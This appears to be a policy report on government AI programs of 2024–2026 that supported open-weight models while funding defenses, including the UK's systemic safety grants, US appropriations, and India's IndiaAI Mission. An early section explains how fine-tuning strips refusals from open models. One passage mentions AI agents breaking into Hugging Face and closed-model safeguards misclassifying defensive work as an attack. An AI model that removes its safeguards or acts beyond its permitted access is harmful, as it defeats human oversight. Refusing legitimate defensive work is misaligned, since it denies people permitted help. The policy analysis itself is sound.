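# Government AI programs of 2024–2025 that backed open models and paid for defenses

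## Open models, defensive spending and how a promise becomes money

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. In 2024 and 2025 several governments declined to restrict such models, or encouraged them, while promising to protect the public by screening orders of synthetic DNA, hardening computer networks, testing models, and paying for research on how society copes with misuse. These policies are compatible in principle, since a government that lets a risky technology spread has a reason to protect the likely targets. Whether they worked together in practice depends partly on budget procedures that announcements rarely mention.

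### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an answer through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and training sets them. A 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications policy agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the effects of publishing a model's weights. Users can customize the model beyond what the developer intended, with far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one would take. The developer can no longer control or monitor how people use it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep its data private but also helps people hide misuse.

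*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a scale of openness for AI models. At the closed end, only the company has access to the model. Further along, the public can use it through an app or a programming interface, and some companies let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases the weights stay on the company's servers, and the model counts as closed. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, so users can download the weights.

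"Open source" is a stricter label, though people often use it for the same models. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the training code and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta uses a restrictive license and withholds the training code. The missing data and code matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain a model.

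The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone because every download is a complete copy. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete a model's page, which will stop many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host to which anyone could send a takedown request. Flaws are also harder to fix after an open release, because the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, while a closed developer can fix the model for every user at once.

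Built-in safeguards are therefore less effective in open models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can reverse that training. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models stripped of their refusals, returned more than 8,000 models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a user can defeat any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only make this more laborious. Filtering harmful material out of the training data seems to help most. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that it resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

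Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restricting distribution, relies on an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. But the paper leaves out that a company can close the account of a customer it catches doing this, which is not possible when someone runs a downloaded model.

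### Defending further along the path to harm

A limit on release works only on models that nobody has released yet, as NTIA noted, and only on developers within the government's reach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help at certain chokepoints. Once a developer has published the weights, however, control over them is gone. A country that bans open release at home therefore still faces foreign models that anyone can download.

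The alternative relies on the fact that a model's output harms nobody until someone acts on it. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus could download a model, strip out its refusals and get instructions. They would still need physical material, and may have to order DNA from a company that makes it to specification. That company can check the sequence and the customer, whichever model they used. If they get past the supplier, disease surveillance may catch the outbreak early, and stockpiled vaccines may limit it.

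Defenses can also limit the harm from a cyberattack when the attacker uses a model. The model can help find a flaw in a utility's software, but the attacker can exploit the flaw only until the utility fixes it. Regular checks and patches shorten that time, network segmentation keeps an intruder from moving between systems, and offline backups let the utility recover without paying a ransom. A faked recording of a politician has to reach an audience to have an effect, so a platform can label it or slow its spread, and the politician can issue a correction that people have learned to look for.

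Defensive investment is public money, staff or rules that strengthen these later steps without limiting which models developers may release. It may have to achieve a lot, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If one in five would-be attackers gets usable instructions from a model with working safeguards, and one in ten of those gets past the DNA supplier, two in a hundred end up with the material. If everyone can get the instructions from a model with its safeguards removed, ten in a hundred do. To bring that back to two, the supplier has to let through only one in fifty instead of one in ten. This assumes the model doesn't help attackers get past the supplier's checks, which may be optimistic. Better checks also stop attackers who never used AI.

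It is unclear whether real defenses can improve that much. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI-assisted harm. They judge that cyber incident response is fairly mature, while software that detects AI-made content is at an early stage. Defensive tools, such as programs that find security flaws, may also help attackers. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may widen it.

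People who want limits on release can accept defensive spending because limits come too late for models already in circulation, and because thieves could take a closed model's weights. They may still think it insufficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that the public needs preparing and that developers should release models in tiers, but also that they must not release a model at all if it cannot be released safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) likens the risks of controlling future models to nuclear proliferation and calls for a serious discussion of the limits of openness. On that view, better protection for a water utility is welcome but doesn't address the main problem. They can also object that too little is being spent. Bengio and colleagues describe known investment in resilience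 as small next to investment in AI itself, and private investment in generative AI alone came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

People who want openness can accept the spending because it deals with misuse and leaves developers free to publish. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that openness "broaden[s] defensive capability". They could cite Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer after the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack, as CBS News reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a closed developer, doubted the companies' wider claim that openness makes safeguards easier to build and thought the opposite at least as likely. Supporters of openness consider defensive spending insufficient if defenders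 cannot get models as strong as the attackers', or if a government pays for defenses now and restricts releases later anyway. Hedlin wants the US not only to allow open-weight models but to make safer ones a national priority.

### How a US promise becomes money

In the United States, a president can promise a program but has to ask Congress for the money. The president does this in a budget request, normally sent in early February for the fiscal year that begins on October 1. The request has no legal force, and Congress can raise or cut an amount, drop a program or add one the president didn't request.

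Congress usually funds programs through two separate laws. An authorization creates or continues a program and may cap its funding. The Congressional Budget Office cites the usual wording, "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum. This wording provides no money. An appropriation lets the agency commit a stated amount, and Congress can pass one even after a program's authorization has expired. A press release that announces an "authorized" $10 million may therefore describe a program that has received no money.

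After the appropriation, the White House budget office releases the money to the agency in portions, often by quarter. The agency then makes an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract or a grant award. An outlay follows when the Treasury pays. A long delay between obligation and outlay can be normal, so low outlays in a program's first year are weak evidence of neglect. In the president's proposals for fiscal 2027, 22 percent of the new spending authority would lead to payments only in later years, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026).

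Funds expire if an agency does not obligate them in time, typically within one to a few years. Congress can also take back unspent funds through a rescission, and in 2025 it rescinded about $9 billion at the president's request.

A lapse in funding occurs when an agency's appropriation runs out before Congress has passed another, and the agency has to shut down most of its work. Congress usually avoids this with a continuing resolution, a stop-gap law that keeps agencies going, typically at the previous year's funding level. Since 1977, Congress has passed all its regular appropriations on time for only three fiscal years. Continuing resolutions are especially awkward for new programs, which have no previous year's funding to continue.

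In an unfunded directive, the president bypasses Congress and instructs an agency to do something, either directly or through a published White House plan, without providing money for it. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit more than Congress has appropriated, and they may use funds only for purposes set by law. So the agency must find the staff and money within its existing budget, go slowly, or wait for a later appropriation. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary on the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, makes the general point that the executive branch has limited means of handing out money, although its signals influence the rest of government and companies. A directive can succeed when the task is cheap, such as publishing guidance, but is less likely to be enough for running a center around the clock.

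### How a UK promise becomes money

British grant programs have fewer public stages. A minister or a public body announces a fund, normally with a maximum amount. The money comes from a departmental budget that Parliament approves, and because the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, it rarely gets much less than it asks for. It is harder to see whether the fund adds to the department's budget or relabels money already in it.

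The funder then opens a call for applications and sets the rules, including the maximum award per project. Assessors choose among the applicants, and the funder signs awards, which correspond roughly to US obligations, and usually pays in instalments as the work proceeds. At each step the amount can shrink without anyone cutting the fund, because too few good proposals arrive or a project ends early. The headline figure is an even less certain guide to spending when it is a ceiling. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute's seed grants were worth up to £200,000 each and up to £4 million in total, so the institute would have had to make at least 20 awards to use the whole sum.

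### Ten million promised, three million spent

Suppose that a US president announces a $10 million program to protect the computer networks of water utilities. Every figure below is invented.

| Stage | Amount | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $10 million | The president asks Congress for the program. |
| Authorization | Up to $10 million | Congress creates it and sets a ceiling. |
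| Appropriation | $6 million | Congress funds part of it and closes an older $2 million program for the same utilities. |
| Obligation | $4 million | A stop-gap law delays the start. The agency signs $4 million of contracts before the year ends, and $2 million expires. |
| Outlay | $3 million | Contractors finish and bill for $3 million of work. The agency still owes $1 million. |

A supporter can accurately call this a $10 million initiative, and a critic can accurately call it a $3 million one. The critic's figure will rise to $4 million a year later, when the last contractor has sent its bill. Neither figure measures what the utilities gained, because they also lost an older program worth $2 million. If the agency would have spent that $2 million in full, only $1 million of the $3 million is extra.

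### Four questions to ask of each program

1. Did the government itself join openness and defense, or did observers join them afterwards? A government joins them when it offers the defenses as its answer to the risks of open models. Two policies in one document, such as the Action Plan's endorsement of open models and its orders on biosecurity and cyber defense, are weaker evidence. The distinction affects what a failure means: if the defenses never arrive, a government that offered them in place of restrictions has lost part of its case for openness, while one that never linked the two has simply run a program badly.

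2. Did it name a sum? Without one there may still be a serious policy, since a rule that DNA suppliers must check their customers costs the state little. But there is no amount for anyone to follow through the stages, and a US instruction to an agency is then probably an unfunded directive.

3. Was the money new, and did the government spend it? "New" means in addition to what the same work received before. An agency can gain a program while it shrinks overall, which is why the cuts at CISA, the lead US civilian cyber-defense agency, bear on promises that name it. "Spent" means paid out by a stated date, with signed commitments counted separately.

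4. What did the program deliver? A grant produces research papers, a competition may produce working software, and a screening rule should produce refused orders. Proof that any of these prevented an attack is scarce, partly because a prevented attack leaves little trace. The fair test is usually whether the promised thing exists and whether the people it was meant to protect use it.

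## The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which the government had founded the year before to test advanced models, would run the program. The institute could now test models, and Donelan presented the grants as the second phase of her plan for AI. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, she described this phase as "making AI safe across the whole of society". On paper, the grants were a defensive investment, since they paid to protect society and did not limit which models developers could release.

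### Acting on the platform instead of the model

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, an FAQ for applicants, defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. Model safety, by contrast, means testing a model for harmful abilities and building safeguards into it.

A researcher in model safety might train an image generator to refuse requests for a fake photograph of a politician. The Seoul announcement instead invited ideas for intervening on the platforms that spread such images. These measures work the same way whichever model made the image. For misinformation in text, the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* listed training a model to be more factual as out of scope and helping people to trust legitimate content as in scope.

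In cybersecurity, testing a model shows how much it could help an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains that systemic research would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability, perhaps by giving defenders AI as well. In biology, the institute suggested AI tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA and identifying new pathogens early.

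But the term also covered AI that goes wrong without an attacker. Trading programs might collude without being told to, or a hospital might depend on a system that suddenly becomes unavailable. UK AISI wanted research on these problems, looking two to five years ahead. Much of the research the program invited would be just as useful if every model were closed, so it is harder to judge the program as an answer to open-weight models.

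### From £8.5 million to 20 awards

UK AISI at first called the awards "fast grants". In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published on the day of Donelan's announcement, the institute expected to make around 20 small exploratory grants and then invite bids for more substantial projects. Applications opened almost five months later, on 15 October. Labour had come to power by then, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes the new government filling in the details of a scheme it had inherited. The first phase had £4 million for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The other £4.5 million would become available "in due course" as further phases opened.

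Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, gave a more commercial reason for the grants than Donelan had. He wanted the country to adopt AI faster, and he thought people would accept this only if they trusted the technology.

The leader of each project had to work for a British organization that could receive public research money or subsidies, such as a university, business, charity or part of government. Nobody could lead more than one application. Foreign researchers could be co-leads, but no more than 30 percent of a grant could go to partners abroad. Grant holders kept the rights to what they produced, but had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and to release any software under an open source license.

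Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, managed the selection for UK AISI. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science, was a delivery partner in the Seoul announcement but no longer one in October, and it later won a grant. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the program received more than 300 applications, so it had no shortage of willing researchers. Over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI chose 20.

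The AI Safety Institute's call for proposals, *Systemic Safety Grants*, set a start date of 5 February 2025 and gave the winners 12 months to spend the money. The list of winners uses the name the institute adopted on 14 February, so the projects probably started slightly late. They were running by about June 2025 and, barring extensions, should have finished by the middle of 2026.

### What the researchers set out to study

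In the project closest to Donelan's example, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute proposed to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to keep it from causing public disorder. Shoaib Ehsan of the University of Southampton and colleagues in London and Australia addressed models that can work out where someone is from a photograph. Such a model threatens privacy whoever runs it, and a stalker with a downloaded copy could use it without any company monitoring them.

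Other teams worked on AI in ordinary use. Adel Bibi and colleagues at Oxford planned ways to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree led a project on overseeing language models in clinical work. Martin Thomson and Richard Waine looked at AI in high-hazard environments. They came from the research center of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and from the firm Emlyn Square. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham wanted to develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

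Going by the titles and UK AISI's short summaries, about four of the 20 projects mainly concern people who use AI against others, through disinformation or invasions of privacy. Most of the rest are about AI that fails or behaves unexpectedly in courts, hospitals, workplaces or telecom networks. No title mentions DNA screening or protecting networks from hackers who use AI, although the government promised research on cyberattacks in both of its announcements. Titles are a rough guide, and some of the work on AI agents may well help with security. Still, the portfolio offers less defense against the misuse of open-weight models than one would expect from its total.

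No public account appears to exist of what the 20 projects found, or of any government department adopting a tool from them. Individual teams may have published papers that UK AISI has not collected. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department at the time, summarized the institute's work in the opening pages of its annual report for the year to March 2026. DSIT (2026) credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models, publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and building software that other testers use, but did not mention the grants in that summary. This is only weak evidence of failure, since exploratory research often takes more than a year to have an effect and annual reports leave out a good deal. But UK AISI had said it wanted governments to take up the program's results quickly.

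### The remaining £4.5 million

The first phase was largely preparation for the second. UK AISI told applicants it would judge the first phase mainly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants and gave researchers a shared understanding of the field.

According to one trade report, the larger phase went ahead. In September 2025, Werner (2024) updated *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, an article on the website of the auditing company BABL AI. The update reported that DSIT had confirmed a second phase in July, worth another £4 million to £4.5 million, with a call for proposals in October and decisions by early 2026.

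UK AISI's own pages do not support this. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes 20 projects and a single application window, already closed, but its text seems to date from about June 2025, before anything DSIT confirmed in July. A later version is stronger evidence. The funding directory Granted AI copied it after UK AISI had opened and closed another fund, the Alignment Project, which it announced on 30 July 2025. In that version, the institute was taking no applications for any program and referred readers to the research areas of "past programmes". A second call could in theory have opened and closed between the two versions, but UK AISI would probably have publicized the winners, as it did at some length for the first call.

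Werner's update also wrongly describes American researchers as co-leading some of the first projects. The list of winners includes institutions in Canada and Australia but none in the United States. Werner also writes that findings from the first round shaped a government report in the summer of 2025, only months after the work began. Werner may have confused the second phase with the Alignment Project, which came out that July.

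The second phase probably never opened, and researchers received at most £4 million of the £8.5 million. They may have received less, because £200,000 was the maximum for each project and UK AISI did not publish the individual awards. Donelan technically kept her word, since she had offered "up to" £8.5 million. Kyle's department had been firmer in October 2024, when it said the fund was worth £8.5 million in total and that the additional cash would come.

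It is unclear whether even the £4 million was new money. It replaced no earlier program, because this was the first grant scheme UK AISI had delivered. But neither announcement specified whether the Treasury had added the money to the department's budget or the department had taken it from existing funds.

### A new name and two newer funds

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work "won't change". *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), his statement to Parliament ten days later, presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done.

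The remit became narrower, at least on paper. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The grant program had been broader. UK AISI's suggested topics for applicants had included the danger that AI in the emergency services would reinforce social biases, a subject that would have fitted the renamed institute's remit badly.

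Kyle's decision did not stop the first phase. The list of winners, which carries the new name, includes projects on courts and workplaces. The decision's influence is easier to see in later funds. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the Munich speech, UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offered universities and non-profits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The main subjects were attacks on AI systems, the misuse of AI and the failure of AI in critical systems. Later descriptions of the fund include "societal resilience", so researchers with systemic projects could still apply.

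The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what their makers and users intend, was much larger. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million, and it had grown to over £27 million by the AI Impact Summit, a successor to the Seoul summit. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of up to £1 million each to more than 60 projects.

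| Fund | Opened or announced | Size | Largest grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million promised, at most £4 million awarded in the first phase | £200,000 | Institutions and infrastructure that use AI |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | AI security, including misuse and safeguards |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million, partly from companies and foreign governments | £1 million | The behavior of AI models |

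These funds did not formally replace the systemic grants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* treats "Systemic Safety Phase 1", the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project as separate schemes, and includes a question about whether applicants rejected by one could reuse their applications for another. Total grant money clearly rose, but some of the increase came from outside the British government. OpenAI added £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Microsoft, Anthropic, charitable funders and the Canadian and Australian governments are also supporters.

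UK AISI had set up the systemic grants to look beyond the models, but most of its later grant money went to research on the models themselves. That research may prevent serious accidents, and developers of open-weight models can use it just as other developers can. It does much less to stop someone who downloads a model to do harm, because that person can retrain it. UK AISI expects to run more academic grant programs but considers another one like the Alignment Project unlikely in 2026.

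### What ministers said about open models

The clearest British statement on open-weight models in this period is in a letter of 24 February 2025 to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that he had ordered the institute to be at the forefront of testing models from any source, whether "open or closed", and that "a security risk is a security risk" whatever its origin. In his statement to Parliament the same day, he praised American companies for taking security seriously and said Britain needed to scrutinize models from every country. DeepSeek had released R1 about a month earlier, and he may have been thinking of Chinese models, though he named none.

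This is a policy of testing open models, and it neither encourages nor restricts their release. UK AISI has since estimated how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability, and Hedlin cites this estimate. Knowing the gap helps defenders plan, but it does not settle whether developers should publish weights.

When the government opened the grants in October 2024, it repeated a commitment to pass a "highly-targeted" law for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It did not explain whether the law would treat a company differently for publishing its weights. DSIT's summary of the year to March 2026 lists an act on data, continuing work on online safety and a bill on cybersecurity, but no law on the most powerful models. The government was more willing to act against particular tools. In February 2025 it announced plans to make it illegal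 to own AI tools optimized for making images of child sexual abuse. A possession offense can in principle cover a model that someone has downloaded and retrained, which a rule for large developers cannot easily do.

None of the official texts about the grants (the Seoul announcement, the first guidance, the call for proposals, the answers to applicants and the list of winners) mentions open-weight models. Kyle's letter and statement refer to open models but don't mention the grants. The requirement to release software under an open source license is a normal condition on publicly funded research and doesn't affect who may publish a model's weights.

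Observers can reasonably see the grants as compatible with support for open models, because acting on platforms works against open and closed models alike. But the government never presented the grants as its answer to the risks of openness. Ministers had made no argument for open models that the missing £4.5 million could undercut, so the shortfall is a failure to complete a research program.

### Security research and DNA orders

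Two other British defenses date from the same period. The first is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which Kyle told the renamed institute to work with, along with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. The Laboratory for AI Security Research is therefore a partner in UK AISI's security work, but it has no formal part in the systemic grants, and Kyle's letter gives no budget for it. The second is the UK's guidance on screening orders of synthetic DNA, published in October 2024, the month the grants opened. Suppliers do not have to follow the guidance, whereas the United States had that year told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that say they screen. A good screening tool would make voluntary checks cheaper, and UK AISI had suggested such tools as a subject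 for the grants, but judging by the titles, none of the winning projects set out to build one.

### The grants beside the institute's own budget

DSIT allocated £66 million to UK AISI for the year from April 2025, when most of the grant work took place. The full £8.5 million for the grants would have been about 13 percent of that, and the £4 million first phase was about 6 percent. The comparison is approximate, because the winners' 12 months may not match the financial year and DSIT may have paid for the grants from a different budget line. Even so, it shows that systemic safety was a lower priority for UK AISI, which mainly tested models and had more than 100 technical staff by 2026.

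The outlook for that budget was flat. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over four years, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". Inflation would reduce the value of a fixed sum, and the plan leaves no obvious room for a larger systemic program. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*).

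In late October 2026, just before the annual Budget, the government changed course and promised UK AISI an additional £120 million. That would raise the institute's funding by half if it covers the same four years as the earlier plan, but the announcement does not give the period. The increase was part of a package for AI security that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts at more than £415 million, nearly 50 times the sum that Donelan had offered in Seoul. The package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in the country's networks and £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield". Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Cyber Shield money includes a £25 million challenge fund for British innovation in AI and cybersecurity.

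Much of this is defensive investment of the kind the systemic grants were supposed to prepare. The biosecurity money, for instance, includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. But the published plans do not mention the grants, and most of the money will build public institutions, so the package is not a delayed second phase. Ministers did not present it as compensation for open models either. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and with flaws that AI had found in the widely used programming language PHP. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives much the same justification that Kyle gave for the grants two years earlier, that the country will gain from AI only if its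 infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand the threats. At the end of October 2026, departments had yet to turn the announcement into contracts and grants.

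## India and the European Union

India put support for AI models and AI safety work under a single program and budget. On 7 March 2024 its Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). The official announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, lists investment in Indian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) and in tools for safe and ethical AI. The European Union used separate measures, with one law that eases the rules for open models, a research grant that pays for building them, and another law that pays for cyber defense.

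### One rupee in five hundred

In December 2024 a member of the upper house of Parliament asked how the government had divided the money. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), gave this breakdown. The shares are calculated from the amounts.

| Component | Five-year allocation (Rs crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
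| Innovation Centre, which supports foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (fellowships and training labs) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The safety component received about one rupee in every 500 budgeted, a fifth as much as the government set aside for overheads. At 2024 exchange rates it was worth a little under £2 million, about half the maximum that UK AISI could award in the first phase of its grants.

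The safety component's small share doesn't prove neglect, because writing auditing software at a university takes far less money than renting thousands of chips. But the component is also small next to other single items in India's AI policy. The government spent Rs 65 crore on its February 2026 AI summit, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. That is three times the safety allocation for five years. BharatGen, a project to build models for Indian languages, had Rs 235.16 crore from a separate science program, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025).

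### From the budget estimate to the money spent

The five-year total is a maximum, and the ministry has to obtain money for the mission each fiscal year, which in India begins on 1 April. Parliament approves a budget estimate, which the finance ministry later replaces with a revised estimate based on the pace of spending. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by members of both houses of Parliament, gives the mission's figures for three years.

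| Fiscal year | Ministry asked for (Rs crore) | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025; no full-year figure found |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | No figure found | No figure found |

By the end of 2025, with more than a third of the period gone, the ministry had spent Rs 276.10 crore, less than 3 percent of the five-year total. Even if it spends all of the revised estimate for 2025–26 and the budget for 2026–27, it will have used less than a fifth of the total after three years.

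The ministry told the committee that it had spent the early period setting up institutions, consulting, and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. This is partly plausible, since the Cabinet approved the mission only weeks before the first fiscal year began. Slow spending is also common in this ministry, which spent Rs 638 crore of the Rs 6,903 crore budgeted for its semiconductor factory program in 2024–25. The finance ministry cut the ministry's allocation because of low spending in the first half of 2025–26, and Business Standard (2026) gives the same reason for the halving of the mission's budget estimate the following year.

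The Rs 1,000 crore allocated for 2026–27 is 50 percent below the previous budget estimate. PRS Legislative Research, which analyzes bills and budgets for Indian legislators, compares it with the revised estimate instead and reports a 25 percent increase. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint that the allocation had gone up from the revised figure, but that the mission's ambitions were still going through a "reality check".

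An August 2026 analysis on the site veda.ng gives a higher figure, reporting that the ministry told Parliament that IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. The two figures may both be correct, because the later one covers nearly six more weeks and counts money IndiaAI received, which it may not have spent in full.

The way the mission buys computing power probably explains part of the delay. IndiaAI mostly signs up private cloud companies instead of buying chips, and pays part of the bill, reportedly about 40 percent, when an approved user rents their GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Because the government pays only as people use the GPUs, it can announce a large capacity at little cost. Officials advertised more than 38,000 GPUs. But according to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, providers had committed 33,099,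 IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418. The ministry has not confirmed those three numbers.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, was more optimistic. In January 2026 he said that the first phase would end in five to six months and that an "AI Mission 2.0" with more money would follow, according to The New Indian Express's *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0*. In August the government was still reporting progress under the original mission.

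### Sarvam and the other funded models

The Indian government had selected 20 foundation-model proposals by August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Twelve were for large multimodal models, which handle more than text, and eight were for small language models. The government had approved subsidized computing time for another 237 projects.

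The startup Sarvam AI provides the clearest case of an open model with mission support. In April 2025 the government chose it to build a 120-billion-parameter model, which the announcement described as sovereign and open-source. The company instead built two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It says it published the weights of both in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

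Press reports put the public subsidy for Sarvam's computing at Rs 98.68 crore, out of a bill of Rs 246.71 crore for 4,096 GPUs over six months. The subsidy is nearly five times the five-year allocation for Safe and Trusted AI. It is reportedly a loan that must convert into shares and could give the government 1 or 2 percent of the company, but no contract is public.

The openness of the other models is less clear. The July 2026 government release, as summarized in Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an article for civil service candidates, lists a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video model from Avataar, without their license terms. It is also unclear whether the mission required winners to publish their weights. Officials usually describe the models as "indigenous" or "sovereign", terms that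 can also apply to closed models. India encouraged some open releases, but its main aim was to have models that Indians had built and could control.

### Thirteen safety projects and an institute

The ministry had picked eight projects for the Safe and Trusted AI component by December 2024. Most dealt with the quality of AI systems in ordinary use. The National Institute of Technology Raipur worked on reducing bias in healthcare systems, and a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi worked on machine learning that protects personal data. IIT Jodhpur worked on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The non-profit Civic Data Labs proposed ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that involves the public in auditing algorithms.

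Machine unlearning addresses the problem of open weights most directly, because a developer might use it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, although retraining may restore that knowledge.

By July 2026 the list had grown to 13, and three of the projects protect people from fakes regardless of which model made them, which is the kind of defensive investment that matters for open models. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are working on Saakshya, a framework for detecting deepfakes. AI Vishleshak checks for forged audio and video, and IIT Kharagpur is building a detector for cloned voices that works during a call or broadcast. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that detection is one of the less mature defenses, and the government's summaries don't mention a police force, broadcaster or platform that uses the tools.

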